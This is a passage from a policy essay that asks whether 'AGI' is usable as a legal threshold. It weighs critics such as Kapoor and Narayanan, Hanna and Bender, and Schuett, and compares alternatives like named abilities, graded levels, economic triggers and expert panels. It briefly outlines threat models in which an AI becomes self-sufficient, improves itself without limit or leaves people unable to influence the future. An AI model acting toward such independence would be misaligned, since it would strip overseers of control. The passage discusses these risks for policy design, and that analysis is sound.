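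Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied in June 2026 by comparing AGI with driving to the Bay Area. The region around San Francisco has no exact border, but a driver in Los Angeles still knows which way to go. A national strategy or a research programme can use "AGI" in the same way. The comparison also shows the term's limits, because a driver who has arrived needs a street address, and a government collecting a local tax needs a boundary on a map.

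Another reply is that some definitions of AGI are measurable. The LEAP forecasting panel's definition sets a percentile, a share of tasks and a maximum cost, and Hendrycks and colleagues assign points. But a lawmaker who picks one definition excludes the others. The LEAP definition is about automating office work, and a law that used it would be clearer if lawmakers stated this in the text.

### Does anything change when AGI arrives?

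Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, argue that even an agreed definition of AGI would be of little use to policymakers. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb's explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and it had immediate effects on the war and world politics. They don't expect AGI to be as clearly recognizable when it is achieved, or to have such immediate effects.

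They argue, roughly, that a new ability affects the economy only once companies have built products around it, retrained staff and reorganised their work, which took decades with electricity and computers. Ability also differs from power, which depends on what people allow a system to do. So nobody can tell on the day of a system's release whether it will transform society. They conclude that a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives governments no reason to act.

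They find a flaw in every type of definition. A definition based on economic effects depends on what happens in the world, so nobody can test for it in a laboratory. For example, society will not let AI run large medical experiments on people, so AI can't fully replace a medical researcher, however able it is. A definition based on inner qualities, such as real understanding, relies on things that are very hard to observe. Benchmarks are easy to apply, but they encourage developers to train for them.

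A legal threshold needs to be easy to check and related to what lawmakers care about. A voting age of eighteen works because anyone can check a birth certificate and age is roughly related to maturity, even though a person's judgement doesn't suddenly change on that birthday. The claim that nothing sudden happens when AI reaches AGI is therefore weaker as an argument about law. AGI fails as a legal threshold mainly because it is hard to check whether a system has reached it.

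Slow adoption is also more reassuring about jobs than about security, because a criminal group needs only one copy of a model that is good at hacking. Kapoor and Narayanan expect business incentives, backed by regulation where necessary, to keep AI under human oversight. These may work for companies that follow the rules, but they offer less protection against someone who steals a model or downloads an open one.

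Some of their evidence is out of date. In spring 2025, they wrote that nobody had released a useful AI agent for booking travel, and that agents could handle only tasks where mistakes had minor consequences. Agents now match professionals on a substantial share of freelance projects. It is too early to tell whether AI's economic effects will take decades, as they claim.

As an important exception, they accept that AI might improve itself without limit, and they want early warning systems for it. They say definitions of AGI don't provide such a warning, because a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being AGI. Toner, who is more worried about sudden change, also puts fully automated AI research first on her list of milestones to use instead of AGI. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider their plans if AI substantially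 automates more than 50% of AI research, or independently completes software projects that last several weeks.

### Can generality itself be dangerous?

A list of separate abilities doesn't answer one argument for the term AGI, which is that some risks may come from the breadth of a system's abilities. In Schuett's extreme case, a system that exceeded human intelligence across the board might leave people permanently unable to influence the future. Toner's list includes "self-sufficient AI", which would no longer need people for energy, chips or anything else.

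A system needs a combination of abilities to be self-sufficient. Ordering parts, scheduling repairs, negotiating with suppliers and managing a power station are all ordinary skills, and a regulator would have no reason to ban any one of them. A regulator might have reason to ban a system that combined them all with the ability to build and maintain its own hardware, but a law that listed only dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens, could miss it.

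This is a good reason for regulators to measure breadth, but they can do that without calling anything AGI. They could require developers to publish a profile like the one DeepMind's researchers proposed, which compares a system with people on ten mental faculties. They could also test whether a system can carry out long projects that need many skills. Kapoor and Narayanan would add that the danger depends on what people connect the system to, so a rule could limit its access to money, factories and power stations.

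### Whose interests does the vagueness serve?

Hanna and Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that the term's vagueness helps the people who sell AI. They say that companies choose definitions that suit their finances, and that awe of AGI leads people to believe software will solve problems such as homelessness and climate change. Governments then, they argue, spend public money on AI, relax the rules and neglect more direct solutions. One of their examples is Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who said that AI's own emissions were not a concern because AGI would solve climate change.

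Hanna and Bender's evidence is better for some of these steps than for others. Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, promised that AGI was coming "very, very soon" at the White House launch of Stargate, a huge investment in AI infrastructure, so the term was clearly used to promote the project. They also link the term to a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House of Representatives had just passed, but they don't show that AGI persuaded anyone to vote for it. The Senate later removed the moratorium. Their description of chatbots as good at one thing, predicting words, is also less convincing now that the same kind of model proves theorems and completes paid work.

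Even if critics of the term are right about the motives behind it, any replacement would also benefit someone. A compute threshold, for example, benefits a company whose model falls just below it. It makes more sense to audit every definition, using an audit like the one in DAF-AGI, than to reject only the one that companies use in their advertising.

### The alternatives

Lawmakers who avoid the term AGI can name particular abilities, grade systems by level, wait for effects on the economy or ask a panel of experts. The best choice depends on whether they want to name a goal or danger, specify a forecast, set a rule's scope or trigger a duty or right.

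| Alternative | Naming a goal or danger | Specifying a forecast | Setting a rule's scope | Triggering a duty or right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named abilities | Good for specific dangers | Good | Good, combined with something easier to check | Good, if there is an agreed test |
| Levels | Good | Good once someone fixes the tasks | Weak until then | Weak until then |
| Economic effects | Good | Good | Poor | Good for labour policy, too late for safety |
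| Expert panel | Poor | Good, because organisers can count votes | Useful for exceptions | Good for hard cases, with written criteria |

Named abilities come closest to meeting Schuett's requirements, but any one of them alone can cover harmless systems as well as dangerous ones. He points out that an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects, but only the robot is likely to hurt anybody. He also considers abilities precise because a system either has them or lacks them. That is true of moving objects, but systems can help a novice build a weapon to varying degrees.

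A rule is more precise when it combines several criteria. For example, a reporting duty could cover models that were trained with more than 10^25 operations and can finish a week-long software project alone, if the developer uses them in its own AI research. The compute threshold would spare small companies the cost of testing, the capability criterion would single out the models that matter, and the use criterion would exclude models used only by customers. Each criterion also gives developers a way to avoid the rule, such as by training a more efficient model that stays just below the compute threshold.

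Levels suit a policy that becomes stricter in steps. Schuett notes that officials in the United States and the EU have adopted an engineering standard with six levels of automated driving, so a graded scale can work in law. But driving is one activity, and the driving levels mainly describe how much the human still has to do. Morris and colleagues propose a similar scale of autonomy, which regulators could probably use too. Their levels of AGI are harder to use because they depend on a list of tasks that nobody has agreed on.

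Economic effects are the right trigger for policies that respond to those effects. American unemployment insurance automatically extends benefits when a state's unemployment rate passes certain levels. Governments could similarly tie retraining money to falling employment in an occupation, without having to prove that AI caused the decline. Evidence of economic effects would arrive too late for safety rules. Economic effects would also be a bad way to set a rule's scope, since a developer can't know beforehand what its customers will do.

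A panel can consider evidence that nobody foresaw when they wrote the rule, and it is harder to game than a fixed test. But its verdict may depend on who sits on it. Suppose four members of a nine-person panel judge AGI by learning efficiency, three by economic value and two by test scores. If a system passes only on test scores, the panel will vote seven to two that it is not AGI. If the government then replaces three of the learning-efficiency members with people who judge by test scores, the panel will vote five to four that the same system is AGI.

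A legislature could reduce this problem by asking the panel a specific question, such as whether a model can do most of a developer's research without human help, instead of whether it is AGI. The law would also need to specify who appoints and pays the members, require them to publish their reasons, and let the developer and outside groups appeal.
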